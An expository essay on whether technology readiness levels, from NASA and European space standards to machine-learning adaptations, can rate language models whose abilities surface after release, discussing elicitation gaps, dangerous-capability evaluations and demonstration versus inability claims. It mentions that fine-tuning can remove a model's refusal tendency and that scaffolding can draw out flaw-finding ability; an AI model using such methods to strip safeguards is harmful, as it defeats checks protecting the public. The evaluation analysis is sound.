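# Can technology readiness levels describe AI models whose abilities are found after release?

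## Readiness levels and the ways a released model is put to use

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) are a nine-step scale of how far engineers have demonstrated a technology, and in what conditions. The scale runs from level 1, where somebody has reported a basic principle, to level 9, where the finished system has worked in real use. NASA, the US space agency, devised it for spacecraft hardware. Other space agencies, defence ministries and research funders later adopted it to decide which technologies are ready to build on, and some people now apply it to artificial intelligence, including the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

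Unlike spacecraft parts, language models mostly have no stated function, which makes it difficult to assign them a readiness level. In a hypothetical case, a company releases a language model in March. An insurer buys access to it only to summarise claims letters, and tests it on old letters, then in one office, then in all of them. By June the summaries are good enough that the insurer's reviewers give the system level 9. In September a programmer connects the same model to a code editor, lets it try each problem fifty times, and finds that it can locate security flaws in commercial software, which no test in March covered. The company has not changed the model, and the insurer's summaries are the same as before. It is unclear what the insurer's level 9 describes in September, or what level, if any, the newly found ability should have.

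### The nine levels

Organisations word the levels slightly differently, but all keep the steps in the same order. The table describes the levels in plain words and follows one technology, terrain relative navigation, through all nine, using the dates given by Beauchamp and Frerking (2023) in *Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide*. A lander with this system photographs the ground as it descends and matches the photographs to images taken from orbit to work out where it is. The system consists of a camera, a motion sensor, a computer and a good deal of software.

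| Level | What has to have happened | Terrain relative navigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have reported a basic principle | 1989: a study for a Mars sample-return mission explores pinpoint landing |
| 2 | Someone has formulated a concept or application | 2004: engineers set out the concept, its benefits and the performance they want |
| 3 | Analysis and experiment show that the critical function can work | 2005: studies match features in descent images to images from Mars orbit |
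| 4 | A component or rough build works in a laboratory | 2007: the algorithms process data recorded earlier on a rocket flight that imitated a Mars landing |
| 5 | A component or more realistic build works in a relevant environment | 2013: a real-time version on prototype hardware runs fast enough for a landing |
| 6 | A prototype system or subsystem works in a relevant environment | 2015: the prototype runs in real time on a crewed helicopter over varied scenes |
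| 7 | A prototype system works in an operational environment | 2015: a vertical-landing rocket makes two pinpoint landings with the prototype |
| 8 | The finished system passes its qualification tests | 2020: the version for the Mars 2020 rover completes its tests |
| 9 | The finished system succeeds in real operation | 2021: the mission uses the system in the final descent to Mars |

Progress through the levels took 32 years. Fifteen of those years passed between levels 1 and 2, while levels 6 and 7 were reached in the same year. So the levels put demonstrations in order but don't measure the distance between them. The international standard for the scale, ISO's *Space systems* (2013), includes an explicit warning that a level does not indicate the effort or cost of reaching the next one.

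Levels 4 and 7 differ largely in where the test takes place. A laboratory test shows that the principle works, without regard to the conditions the product will later face. The operational environment is where the product will actually be used, which for a Mars lander is Mars. A relevant environment lies in between, and ISO defines it as the smallest part of the operational environment needed to demonstrate the critical functions. Beauchamp and Frerking illustrate it with a proposed six-metre folding space telescope that has to work at 30 kelvin, about −243 °C. Engineers built one-metre mirrors from different materials, each representing a single petal of the telescope, and tested them at that temperature because cold was the threat to the optics. They then extrapolated the results to the full-sized mirror.

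To pick a relevant environment, one must first know what an element (the part or system under review) is for and what might stop it working. The standard assumes this and defines an element's function as its "intended effect".

### From NASA to the European Union

*From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017) traces the idea of technology readiness levels to 1969, when NASA was planning space stations to follow the Apollo programme. Crews already held flight readiness reviews before a launch, and planners suggested a similar review to check whether a vehicle that existed only on paper could be built. A NASA researcher drew up a seven-level scale in 1974, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020). NASA did not formally define the levels until 1989.

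By then NASA had a practical reason to want the levels, because it had decided to develop some technologies before any mission needed them, and these could not be proven in flight. Its managers had also found from earlier research projects that missions tended to use the results when researchers had brought the work close to flight readiness. The highest of the seven levels was a system validated in space. John Mankins of NASA added levels 8 and 9, and in 1995 wrote the white paper that discussed each level with examples.

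In 1999 GAO applied NASA's scale to US weapons programmes and found that they had accepted technologies at levels ranging from 2 to 9. The immature technologies accounted for most of the extra cost and delay. GAO recommended that the Department of Defense acquire nothing below level 7. The department adopted the scale, so its suppliers had to learn it, and other countries' armed forces copied the practice.

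The scale came to Europe through the European Space Agency (ESA), which published its own handbook in 2008 and now uses the 2013 ISO standard. ISO confirmed that standard in June 2024 without issuing a new edition. From 2014, the European Union's research programme Horizon 2020 used levels to define which projects it would fund, in fields from nanotechnology to transport. One call, on paper-based electronics, was for projects that would start at level 3 and aim for level 5.

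Héder thinks the scale lost much as it spread to other fields, mainly because most of them received the nine phrases without the assessment guides that NASA and the US military had written to go with them. He adds that in information technology, where the environment keeps changing, a level means little without a named environment and a date. Official practice differs on software. The ISO standard applies primarily to space hardware, and NASA has dropped software levels from its guideline, whereas GAO's guide covers hardware, software and processes. Several groups have since written versions of the scale for machine learning.

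### How reviewers assign a level, and what hangs on it

In a readiness assessment, a team examines evidence and assigns a level. In NASA's version, as Beauchamp and Frerking describe it, the developer and the customer first agree on the requirements, which state what the technology must do, in what environment and for how long. The team then identifies which elements are new technology. A new design that stays within the bounds of what is already proven counts as standard engineering and gets no level. Next the team decides how much of the surrounding system each test must include. It then assesses each element against a list of questions about the agreed requirements, the analysis, the test results and the documents. An element passes only if every answer is positive and supported by objective evidence.

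Last, the team combines the results. A system's level can be no higher than that of its lowest-rated part, so a system with parts at levels 9, 7 and 5 can be at level 5 at most. A component tested on its own cannot rise above level 5 either, however well it performs. Level 6 requires engineers to test the whole system, or to show by analysis that the connections between the parts are routine and that combining them produces no new behaviour. In a talk, *The TRA Tool*, the spacecraft engineer Popovich (2025) objects that taking the lowest number oversimplifies, since it leaves out how mature the connections are. Engineers have proposed separate integration scales to measure this.

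An assessment identifies gaps in the evidence. It does not predict whether a project will meet its budget, schedule or performance goals, and GAO stresses that it does not assign a level of risk. Handbooks also have rules for lowering a proven system's readiness level when it moves into a new design or setting.

Large sums still depend on the result. The most common threshold is level 6. NASA treats it as a success criterion at the preliminary design review, the checkpoint before detailed design begins. In its 2008 handbook, which Popovich quotes, ESA expects most technologies to be at level 6 or 7 when a development project formally starts, and GAO wants at least 6 and preferably 7 before product development. The reason is largely money, since a mistake found at level 6 still costs fairly little. Héder cites a chief scientist at Boeing who looked back over the company's projects in 2008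 and concluded that most had reached level 6 before committing a tenth of their total funds.

US law on major weapons programmes has a similar gate, Milestone B, which is the approval to enter engineering and manufacturing development. Before granting it, the responsible official once had to certify that the technology had worked in a relevant environment, which the Pentagon interpreted as level 6. Since an amendment in December 2024, the U.S. Code has required the official only to confirm that the decision took such a demonstration into account. Counsel Stack's *Major defense acquisition programs* records a further amendment in December 2025, which removed a different requirement but kept this one.

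### What a released model consists of

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible token, a word or part of a word, is to come next. It writes an answer by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them.

A developer trains a model by starting with random weights, running the model on an enormous amount of text, comparing its predictions with the token that came next, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds of training reward the model for following instructions, declining certain requests and solving problems whose answers a computer can check. The developer chooses the data and the rewards but doesn't write a list of abilities into the weights, so a finished model has no equivalent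 of the specification sheet that comes with a camera or a valve.

After release, a model's weights stay fixed unless someone trains it further, so the insurer and the programmer in the opening case use the same weights but in different configurations. A configuration is the weights together with the prompts, tools, software and computing budget used with them.

The prompt is the text that the model receives, and changing its wording can change the output. For example, a user may ask for step-by-step working or put three solved examples before the real problem.

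Scaffolding is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a plan of work. In a simple loop, the software sends the model a goal and a list of commands it may use, the model writes a command, and the software runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This lets a model that only produces text edit files or search the web. Programmers often call scaffolding a harness, and they tend to judge it together with the model. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, recalls that the coding agent Claude Code had existed since February 2025, but that such agents became dependable enough for daily work only when developers paired them with two models released that November, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The scaffolding was already in use and the weights changed, whereas in the insurer's case the scaffolding changed around a model already in use.

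The computing budget is the amount of computation the user pays for each time the model runs. A larger budget allows longer reasoning before an answer, or more attempts. If a model solves a certain kind of problem with probability *p* on each try, the tries are independent, and a correct solution is easy to recognise, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 5%, fifty tries give about a 92% chance of success. A tester who allowed only one try would therefore describe the same weights very differently from a user who allows fifty.

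Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further, usually on far less data than the original training used. It can adapt the model to a specialist task or remove its tendency to refuse requests.

The way a developer releases a model determines who can fine-tune it or attach scaffolding. With closed access, the weights stay on the developer's computers and customers send text to the model over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse, restrict fine-tuning, or withdraw the model. With open weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines, fine-tune it and attach any scaffolding, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

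### Elicitation and tests for dangerous abilities

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance on a task through prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance in a test and the same model's performance with better elicitation methods. If testers in March get a model to solve 20 of 100 programming tasks, and another team in September gets it to solve 45 with better scaffolding, the gap is 25 tasks. That figure is relative to September's methods, and a better method in December would widen the gap.

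Testers count fine-tuning as elicitation when a small amount of it brings out an ability that the model seems to have gained in its original training. With enough data, though, fine-tuning teaches the model new abilities, and there is no clear boundary between the two cases.

The size of the gap matters most in a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or giving useful help to someone making a biological weapon. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers used a weak prompt, gave the model too few tools or stopped too early. Testers can't tell which from the score alone, so they put much of their work into elicitation. Unlike a NASA review team, they are testing for an ability that no customer ordered and that the developer may well have tried to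 train away.

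## What the hardware handbooks say when a proven system is changed or reused

The handbooks for space and defence hardware have rules for putting a proven system to a new use, a case similar to that of language models, which the handbooks do not cover. These rules follow from what a readiness level is. In NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to the agency's systems engineering handbook, a level is "a description of the performance history of a given system", or of one of its parts.

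A readiness level records only what has already happened, and it doesn't show whether the design is good. The US Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) states that levels "are not a measure of design validity". Higher levels also apply to a narrower range of uses. Beauchamp and Frerking tie the low levels to the needs of a generic class of missions, and levels 6 to 9 to the requirements of one specific mission. A level 9 rating therefore provides a lot of information about one use and very little about any other.

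### The heritage rule

A heritage system is a system proven in one use that engineers reuse in another design or environment. GAO lists the changes that matter: a different form, fit or function; an environment other than the one the system originally qualified for; or a new manufacturing process.

Suppose a camera has worked for years on satellites in Earth orbit and stands at level 9, and a team now wants to use it on a planetary lander. Under NASA's rule, reviewers ask whether the architecture (the design of the surrounding system) and the environment have changed. Both have, so the camera drops to level 5 before any testing. Engineers then compare the new use with the old one and may run more tests. If the two are close enough, the camera can rise to level 6 or 7. NASA says the most important thing to realise about the rule is that this comparison cannot return the camera to level 9.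 To regain that level, the camera has to succeed in a mission of the new kind.

The camera has not become worse, and its level 9 still holds for the satellites. NASA's 2020 *Technology Readiness Assessment Best Practices Guide* gives the example of a technology that is at level 9 for observing the Earth from low orbit and, at the same time, perhaps at level 4 for a landing on Venus.

The guide also contains a flow chart for deciding whether an element counts as heritage. Someone must already have demonstrated the element's function, form and fit in operation. The new environment must be less harsh than the old one, the manufacturing process must be the same, and the receiving system must be able to handle the connections. An element that fails any of these tests counts as standard engineering or as new technology.

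The handbooks are strict because people trust familiar parts too much. In 2002 GAO found that the US Army had overestimated how mature the technologies were in Crusader, an artillery system it had been developing since 1994. The Army had failed to identify all the critical technologies, which the Department of Defense attributed partly to long experience with some of them. Engineers can also trust unchanged software too much. The first Ariane 5 rocket carried navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster, so a number became too large for the space the program allotted to it, and in June 1996 the rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute after launch.

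### The lowest part sets the level

NASA rates a system no higher than its lowest-rated part. If all the parts are mature but nobody has run them together, it rates the system lower than the parts. How much lower depends on how complicated the integration is, which senior engineers have to judge.

In the case of the insurer and the programmer, the programmer's configuration combines a model that has been in service for months, a code editor that millions of people might use, and a software loop that the programmer wrote last week. The loop might be at level 3, so the whole configuration is at level 3 at most. That rating is sensible for a company deciding whether to depend on the tool, but it is close to useless for someone worried about break-ins, because even a tool that finds one real flaw in fifty attempts is good enough for an attacker.

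The rule of taking the lowest number keeps people from relying too early on a system that might not work, but it understates the danger when the fear is that the system will work. It also does not reflect any new behaviour that the parts produce together.

### The European reuse tables

European practice is more detailed. The European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations write common space standards through a body called ECSS. Its *Technology readiness level (TRL) guidelines* (2017) start from the principle that a level is valid for one element, at one time, in one defined environment, and then set out how much of that level still applies after each kind of reuse.

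| What is different in the new use | What happens to the old level |
|---|---|
| Nothing: same product, maker and process, and the earlier tests were at least as severe as the new project demands | It stands |
| The product is the same, but its earlier tests were milder or different | It becomes 6 |
| The design, materials, tools, process or supplier | It lapses. A new assessment can give 4 to 6, and less than 6 if the change affects the technology behind the critical function |
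| The operational environment, but not the part of it that matters for the critical functions | It becomes 5 or 6 |
| The operational environment, including that part | It becomes 4 at most |
| The source code of a piece of software | It lapses, and a new assessment will probably give 4 or 5 |

ECSS and NASA roughly agree on how to rate an unmodified product with the wrong test record. ECSS gives it a 6 and NASA gives it a 5, but the ISO scale that ECSS adopted has an extra step for tests on reduced-size builds. By ECSS's own conversion, its level 6 equals level 5 on NASA's 1995 scale. Anyone who compares levels from different handbooks therefore has to check which scale each reviewer used.

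The last row of the table is the closest the handbooks come to a trained model. ECSS distinguishes a *customised* software product, whose source code has been modified, from a *tailored* one, which has been adapted without touching the code, for instance by changing its settings. A customised product automatically loses its level. A tailored one doesn't, though it still has to pass qualification as part of the complete software before it can reach level 7.

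Fine-tuning a language model looks like customising, since it alters the weights, while new prompts and scaffolding look like tailoring, since they leave the weights alone. The distinction makes sense for ordinary software, because settings select among functions that programmers wrote and could have tested. A model's developer never wrote such a set of functions. The programmer in September only "tailored" the model and got an ability that was absent from every test, while the insurer could fine-tune the weights lightly on its own letters and perhaps notice no difference. Whether someone has changed the code is therefore a poor guide to how much a trained model's abilities have changed.

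The other rows are easier to apply. If the insurer keeps the same prompt, letters and weights, the system keeps its level. If the insurer uses the same configuration on hospital records, the level falls because the earlier tests don't match the new demands. If the company that sells the model changes the weights but keeps the product name, the insurer has a modified product and, strictly, no level until it tests again. Some scales written for machine learning include a planned return to an earlier level, called a switchback.

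Under ECSS, software qualified for a less critical job also needs re-engineering before it can be used in a more critical one, and its level drops in the process. The handbook treats criticality, which depends on the consequences of failure, as separate from maturity. But all of these rules concern a known function in a new setting, and a reviewer can't use them to learn what else the system can do.

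### A formula for what better methods add

Some notation makes the remaining problem easier to see. Call the weights *w* and the task *t*. A method *m* is everything in a configuration except the weights, and *S*(*w*, *m*, *t*) is the score that the weights get on the task with that method. *M* is the set of methods that somebody has tried. The best score over the set is

*C*(*w*, *M*, *t*) = the largest *S*(*w*, *m*, *t*) for any *m* in *M*.

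When *M* grows, *C* can rise or stay the same, but it cannot fall. The old methods are still in the set, so whatever produced the old best score is still available, and a new method that does worse makes no difference. The elicitation gap is then

gap = *C*(*w*, *M* later, *t*) − *C*(*w*, *M* tested, *t*),

which is never negative as long as the later set contains the tested one.

The table below gives the model in the opening case invented scores on two tasks. Testers in March tried only the first two methods, but by September people had tried all four.

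| Method | Finding planted security flaws | Summarising claims letters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 6% | 93% |
| Three solved examples in the prompt | 11% | 95% |
| Code editor and test runs | 28% | 90% |
| Code editor, test runs and fifty attempts | 64% | 90% |

For finding flaws, *C* is 11% in March and 64% in September, so the gap is 53 percentage points. For summarising letters, *C* is 95% on both dates and the gap is zero, even though the newer methods do slightly worse. The weights are the same throughout. A model therefore has a separate elicitation gap for each task and each pair of method sets, and a small gap on one task is no evidence about the gap on another. If the company had decided in March to add safeguards if the model could find half of the planted flaws, its testers would have correctly reported 11% and the company would have added none.

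In the formula, *C* refers to true scores, but testers have only measured ones. If they try twenty methods that all have a true success rate of 50%, each on its own hundred tasks, the best will score about 59% on average through luck alone. Careful testers therefore rerun the winning method on fresh tasks before they report a gap.

Fine-tuning is awkward too, because it changes *w*. One can count "train on at most this much data, then run" as another method, but the data limit has to be explicit. Otherwise, one can no longer learn much from *C* about the weights the developer released.

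The developer of a closed-weight model can reduce the set of methods available to outsiders. This can lower the best score outsiders can reach, but it does not change what the weights could do with the old methods. With open weights, the set mostly grows as people publish new methods. How large the gap gets for real models has to be measured.

### Demonstration claims and inability claims

A demonstration claim is that a system has done a stated task in stated conditions. In the notation, this means at least one method raises the score to a threshold *s*. One success of the required quality proves the claim, and no later discovery can undo it. If the model found 64% of the flaws in September, it can find 64% of such flaws, whatever people try in December.

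An inability claim is the claim that a system cannot do a task by any method. It is true only if *C*(*w*, *M*, *t*) stays below *s* when *M* contains every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Testers see only the best score over the methods they tried, which is a lower bound on the best score over all methods. A high score is therefore enough to prove a demonstration claim, but a low score does not settle an inability claim. Someone may later find a method that reaches *s* with the same weights, which would show that the claim was false all along.

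A readiness level is a demonstration claim with a good deal of paperwork behind it. The insurer's level 9 means that this model, with this prompt, summarised real letters in the insurer's offices and met the insurer's requirements. That is the right kind of evidence for deciding whether to buy. A developer who wants to release a model without special safeguards, on the grounds that it can't help anyone build a weapon, needs an inability claim, and no readiness level contains one, high or low. (The developer could instead rely on safeguards and make a claim about those, which needs different evidence.)

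Physics sets upper limits that let hardware engineers show what a system cannot do, such as a battery releasing more energy than its chemistry stores or a rocket with a certain thrust lifting a certain mass. The Department of Defense similarly lets reviewers extend the results of a few tests to the full range of intended uses if a body of data or "accepted theory" justifies it. Nobody has a theory that predicts from a large language model's weights the best score that any method could reach. Testers can try hard, report their methods and budget, and leave a margin. This supports a claim about those methods and that budget, which is weaker than a claim of inability but can still be useful.

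### A function that nobody named

Every later step of an assessment depends on the function that the developer and customer agreed on at the start. The Department of Defense defines a relevant environment by the "full spectrum of intended operational employments". Its tests in the operational environment are meant to reveal unknown design problems, but only those that might affect the *required* functions. For software at level 8, it expects the developers to have tested all functionality. ECSS calls for a formal definition of the domain of use at level 5, and validation against the requirements of that whole domain.

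These demands are reasonable for a flight computer, but a general-purpose language model can be used for roughly anything that people can put into text, and nobody can list all its functions, let alone test them. Reviewers can still rate the functions that someone has named. The others have no level, not even level 1, which would require researchers to have reported a basic principle. Nobody has looked at these functions, and a reader who sees only the insurer's 9 can't tell that anything is missing.

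I don't think NASA's definitions support using the heritage rule to put the flaw-finding ability at level 5 as a proven model in a new architecture, because finding flaws is a new function. The camera keeps a 5 because it is still a camera, and its record in orbit is some evidence that it will take pictures on another planet. The model's record with claims letters is no evidence that it finds security flaws. In NASA's published flow chart, a new function points towards new technology, which starts with no track record.

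A technology that starts with no level can still advance quickly, since ECSS notes that it does not have to pass through every level in turn. The flaw-finding ability had no level in August, and in September the programmer used it on real commercial software, which is the sort of setting that level 7 requires. The programmer probably didn't write down requirements or keep proper test records, so a review team would refuse level 7 for lack of evidence, even though the flaws in the software are real. ECSS treats small educational satellites the same way, because their parts may have worked in orbit but usually lack the documents that a later mission needs.

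### Voyager 2 and old drugs with new uses

One could object that hardware also acquires new uses after launch, so none of this is special to language models. The handbooks have a modest example. The Robotic External Leak Locator went to the International Space Station as a technology demonstration, and NASA records that operators later used it to find the likely source of an ammonia leak in the station's cooling system. But this move from trial to service didn't give it a new function, because its designers had built it to locate leaks.

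Voyager 2 is a stronger case. NASA launched the probe in 1977 to study Jupiter and Saturn, on a path that would let it continue to Uranus and Neptune. After it passed Saturn in 1981, engineers had more than four years to prepare it for Uranus, where sunlight is weaker and the radio link is slower. They reprogrammed a backup computer to compress pictures, which cut the data for each one by more than half. They also switched on an error-correcting encoder that the probe had carried but not used, and programmed the probe to turn slightly during long exposures so that the images wouldn't smear. It returned pictures from Uranus in 1986 and from Neptune in 1989. In the notation above, the hardware stayed fixed, the set of methods grew, and the best score rose.

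Drugs are a closer comparison still, because nobody designed their extra effects. Pfizer tested sildenafil against chest pain, noticed an unexpected effect in the volunteers, and in 1998 won US approval to sell it for erectile dysfunction as Viagra. In 2005 it was also approved for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative that its maker advertised as safe, and was withdrawn there in 1961 after causing severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1964 a doctor in Jerusalem gave it to leprosy patients to help them sleep and saw their painful skin inflammation clear up. The maker's claim of safety was an inability claim that rested on too few tests, and nobody had named treating this inflammation as a function of the drug.

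The objection is right about the logic. The formula applies to anything people can use in more than one way, and readiness levels have never covered uses nobody had thought of, so the differences are practical rather than logical.

| | Voyager 2 | An approved drug | A released language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The hardware | The molecule | The weights |
| Who can try a new use | One team of engineers with access to NASA's antennas | Researchers, and doctors who may prescribe outside the approved uses | Any customer, or with open weights anyone with a suitable computer |
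| Time to see whether it works | Months or years of preparation | Usually months or years | Often minutes |
| Cost of a failed attempt | Possibly the spacecraft | Possibly a patient's health, and the price of a trial | Often a few cents or dollars of computing |

Together, these differences of degree change how people find new uses. Few people try a new use that takes years and a large team, and those who do have good reason to check it first. A bad command could have ended Voyager's mission, so its engineers tested new programs on the ground before sending them. Someone with a new prompt can run it right away, and when thousands of people do so, the set of methods grows every day.

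Drug regulators have dealt with part of this problem for decades. They approve a drug for a named use, and a company that wants to advertise another use has to provide new evidence. It can often reuse what it knows about safe doses. Reviewers could likewise rate language models one function at a time. Regulators also collect reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale, because they assume the trials have missed some.

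Space projects have less need of such reports, because the team that reuses a part normally knows it is doing so. ECSS calls for a new assessment when a project plans to rebuild an element or reuse it under different conditions, and that project has a manager, a schedule and a review board. The programmer in September has none of these, and no reason to tell the insurer or the developer what the model has just done.

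## Readiness scales rewritten for machine learning

Several groups have rewritten the readiness levels for machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from data. They usually criticise the original scale because a learned system can pass a demonstration and then fail on data unlike its training data. The case of the insurer and the programmer raises two questions about each proposal: what happens to the level when a system in service changes, and whether any step has reviewers look for abilities that nobody asked for. The proposals have detailed rules on the first question and very little on the second.

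### A ten-level scale for machine-learning projects

*Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes the most detailed of these scales. Its authors, who work at universities, NASA and companies such as Nvidia and Spotify, regard NASA's own process as overkill for most software but want to keep its discipline, because machine-learning teams often train a model on a few tidy datasets and rush it into a product. The table gives their levels beside an invented project in which the insurer builds its own summariser from scratch.

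| Level | What the team does | The insurer's project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | States a principle and its mathematics | A researcher works out a new way to train a summariser |
| 1 | Runs small experiments on sample data | A small model learns from a few hundred made-up letters |
| 2 | Proves the principle in a simulated setting and writes formal research requirements | The model summarises public documents that resemble letters |
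| 3 | Writes prototype code with tests and clear interfaces | Engineers rebuild the research code |
| 4 | Proves the concept on real data | The model summarises old claims letters, and staff count the errors |
| 5 | Turns the model into a specific capability and hands it to product staff | The job is now "summarise claims letters for claims handlers" |
| 6 | Writes product-quality code for named uses | Engineers build the version that staff will use |
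| 7 | Integrates the product with existing systems | The summariser reads from the claims database |
| 8 | Tests the final form under expected conditions | It runs in the background while staff work as before |
| 9 | Deploys the system and monitors it | Staff rely on the summaries, and the team tracks errors |

Each level ends with a review in which a panel either lets the technology move up or lists the work still to do. The head of the laboratory is the only reviewer at level 0, engineers join at level 3, and by level 8 everyone with a stake in the product has a representative on the panel. As at NASA, a system has the same level as its lowest-rated part.

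Few projects start at level 0. In Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' 2021 preprint, a team with an off-the-shelf model for recognising objects could start at level 3 but could not skip any level after that. The researchers complain that companies commonly skip levels 5 to 7 by taking a pretrained model, fine-tuning it on their own data and deploying it.

A TRL Card accompanies the technology through the levels and records its owners, versions, data, assumptions and intended use. One example covers a level 4 program that helps experts examine images of brain tissue. The program classifies the five main types of brain cancer with over 97% accuracy, assuming that every image comes from exactly the same sensor as the training images. Under intended use, the card requires a human expert to take part and states that nobody has yet validated the program for other disease areas. The card is more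 informative than the level number alone. If the insurer's level 9 came with one, a reader could at least see that the 9 applied to claims letters and that other uses were untested.

At level 5, Lavin and colleagues use "capability" to mean a technology with a specific job in a larger process. Their example is a mobile robot that produces depth images from two cameras, as opposed to the learning technique behind it. The term can mislead readers from AI safety, where it means anything a model can do, wanted or not. When the insurer's summariser reaches level 5, the team has defined one capability in Lavin and colleagues' sense but learned nothing about the model's other abilities.

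"Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems" calls its framework proven, based on project histories largely from the authors' own work. These histories make a good case that early reviews catch problems with data and integration, but they include no comparison with similar projects that didn't use the scale.

### Switchbacks and lapsed ratings

Hardware reviewers lower a heritage system's level when it moves to a new setting. Lavin and colleagues go further and treat moving back as a normal part of development. In a switchback, a component returns to an earlier level and must meet that level's requirements and pass its reviews again, so retraining the model on more data is not enough.

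A *discovery switchback* happens when integration reveals a technical gap that, for instance, sends part of a level 4 project back to level 2. A *review switchback* happens when a panel decides to send something back, often because money or priorities have changed. An *embedded switchback* is a return that the process prescribes in advance. The most important embedded switchback for a released model applies at level 9, where any change to a component of the deployed version sends it back to level 7 or earlier.

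If the insurer rewrites its prompt, the summariser returns to level 7 under this rule, and the team repeats the integration tests, including a run on a "golden dataset", a fixed set of examples for comparing successive models. The same happens if the insurer learns that the company selling the model has replaced its weights. This rule suits a language model better than the European rule for reused software, which is stricter about changed code than about changed settings. Lavin and colleagues cite the principle "changing anything changes everything" from earlier work on machine-learning software, because engineers can seldom change one part of a learned system without affecting the rest.

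The rule has a practical limit for anyone who buys a finished model. The paper advises teams against switching back to a level they never went through, since they may lack the people and knowledge for the work. The insurer can retest or replace the purchased model, but can't return to the research that produced it.

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) adds expiry dates to readiness ratings. It rates agents, programs in which a language model plans its work, calls tools and decides when to stop. Each rating runs from 0 to 7 "stripes" and covers one released version. It lapses when the developer releases the next version, and assessors must redo any rating more than twelve months old before reusing it. If a rating is based on actual runs that depend on a model endpoint (the address through which the agent reaches its model), it also lapses when that endpoint changes.

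Their trial shows how much a level can depend on which evidence the assessors see. They had language models apply the scheme to 30 public agents, using only code and documentation. Seventeen agents got one stripe, one got two, and the other 12 could not be decided because the judges had not seen the necessary files. When the judges rated the same evidence again, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same, but when they saw a different selection of evidence, only 11 of 22 did. A changed level may therefore reflect a change in the evidence rather than in the agent.

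Apart from the twelve-month limit, these lapses and automatic returns happen only when somebody changes the rated system. By September nobody had changed the insurer's summariser, so it would stay at level 9 on Lavin and colleagues' scale. The programmer's tool would count as a separate project with its own level.

### Decline in service

A learned system can get worse while its weights and code stay the same. Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as when a flood brings the insurer thousands of letters of a kind it rarely received before. Concept drift is a change in what counts as a correct output, for example when the insurer starts to cover a type of damage that its summaries used to leave out.

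Lavin and colleagues make monitoring for both central to level 9. The team logs statistics on inputs and outputs, sets up automatic checks, and meets regularly to decide whether to send anything back. One of their examples is a NASA project that uses cameras to find meteors. Smoke or cloud can change the view of the sky, and at the project's stations in Australia and New Zealand, fireflies and other insects showed up as false meteors.

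Such logs could reveal an unexpected use, but only to someone who holds the logs of that use. The insurer's logs contain only claims letters. A company that serves a closed model to many customers could see more, and nobody has a complete log for an open-weight model. In any case, the checks Lavin and colleagues describe are meant to detect loss of quality in a known job.

Failure in new conditions is also the main worry in national security. Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024), in *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*, set out an AI Readiness Level for that field. They interviewed defence experts, who thought the ordinary scale an ineffective measure for AI, according to Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*. Under the proposal, a system can advance only if it meets a minimum standard at each of five gates. Browne and Bailey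 (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, explain them:

- Alignment: the system's behaviour fits its commanders' intentions and stays within legal and ethical limits. A weapon that circles over an area looking for targets, for example, has to respect no-strike zones.
- Justified confidence: tests in varied and hostile conditions give good reason to trust it, and its users know how often it errs.
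- Governance: named people are accountable for the system, keep track of its versions, monitor it and can shut it down.
- Data readiness: the training and test data match the conditions of use. A drone that learned to see from summer pictures would score low for winter.
- Human readiness: operators have learned how to use the system and when to doubt it.

Vasquez and colleagues report the best-known result, that a commercially mature system at level 9 on the ordinary scale can rate only level 1 on this one. But the systems that Browne and colleagues rated were hypothetical. These cases show that, under the scale's gates, years of successful sales don't make up for missing oversight or unsuitable data, but they can't show how many real products would drop that far.

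Browne and Bailey say explicitly that a system can be ready when it enters service and "un-ready" later, because someone has retrained it or its performance has drifted. They want operators to log its performance, and a newly found type of failure leads to a new assessment, but they don't extend this to newly found abilities. Part of the reason may be their scope, which is narrow AI with a specific task, such as recognising targets or finding a route. However, they include language processing for intelligence analysis, and a military buyer might well use a general-purpose model for that narrow task, even though the model could do much else.

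### How the breadth of a claim affects the level

Vasquez and colleagues' AI Readiness Level has the same name as the national-security scale but works differently. It combines Lavin and colleagues' levels, a European Commission adaptation that charts readiness against generality, and a 2019 list of AI-specific weaknesses. They want a person or a language model to be able to assign a level from a written description alone.

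The rating starts from the most realistic setting in which the work has succeeded. Tests on public benchmarks support level 3, real data from the intended use level 5, a pilot level 7, and sustained operation with monitoring level 9. A product on the market without monitoring gets level 8 at most. These levels don't exactly match those of Lavin and colleagues, whose level 5 corresponds to level 6 here.

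Known weaknesses then limit the result:

level = min(*ℓ*, *c*₁, …, *c*₆, *ρ*).

Here *ℓ* is the level that the evidence supports. The six caps *c*₁ to *c*₆ concern task specification, access to data, data quality, the legality of using the data, expert knowledge, and the choice and testing of the learning method. Each cap is 9 if the description reveals no problem, and 6 or 4, depending on severity, if it reveals one. The last term, *ρ*, is 7 for a system in a regulated field without a stated certificate, and 9 otherwise.

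Suppose the insurer describes a year of monitored use, so *ℓ* is 9. It also admits that it never measured quality on scanned handwriting, and the assessor sets the data-quality cap at 6. The assessor counts insurance as a regulated field and finds no certificate, so *ρ* is 7. The level is the smallest of these three numbers, 6.

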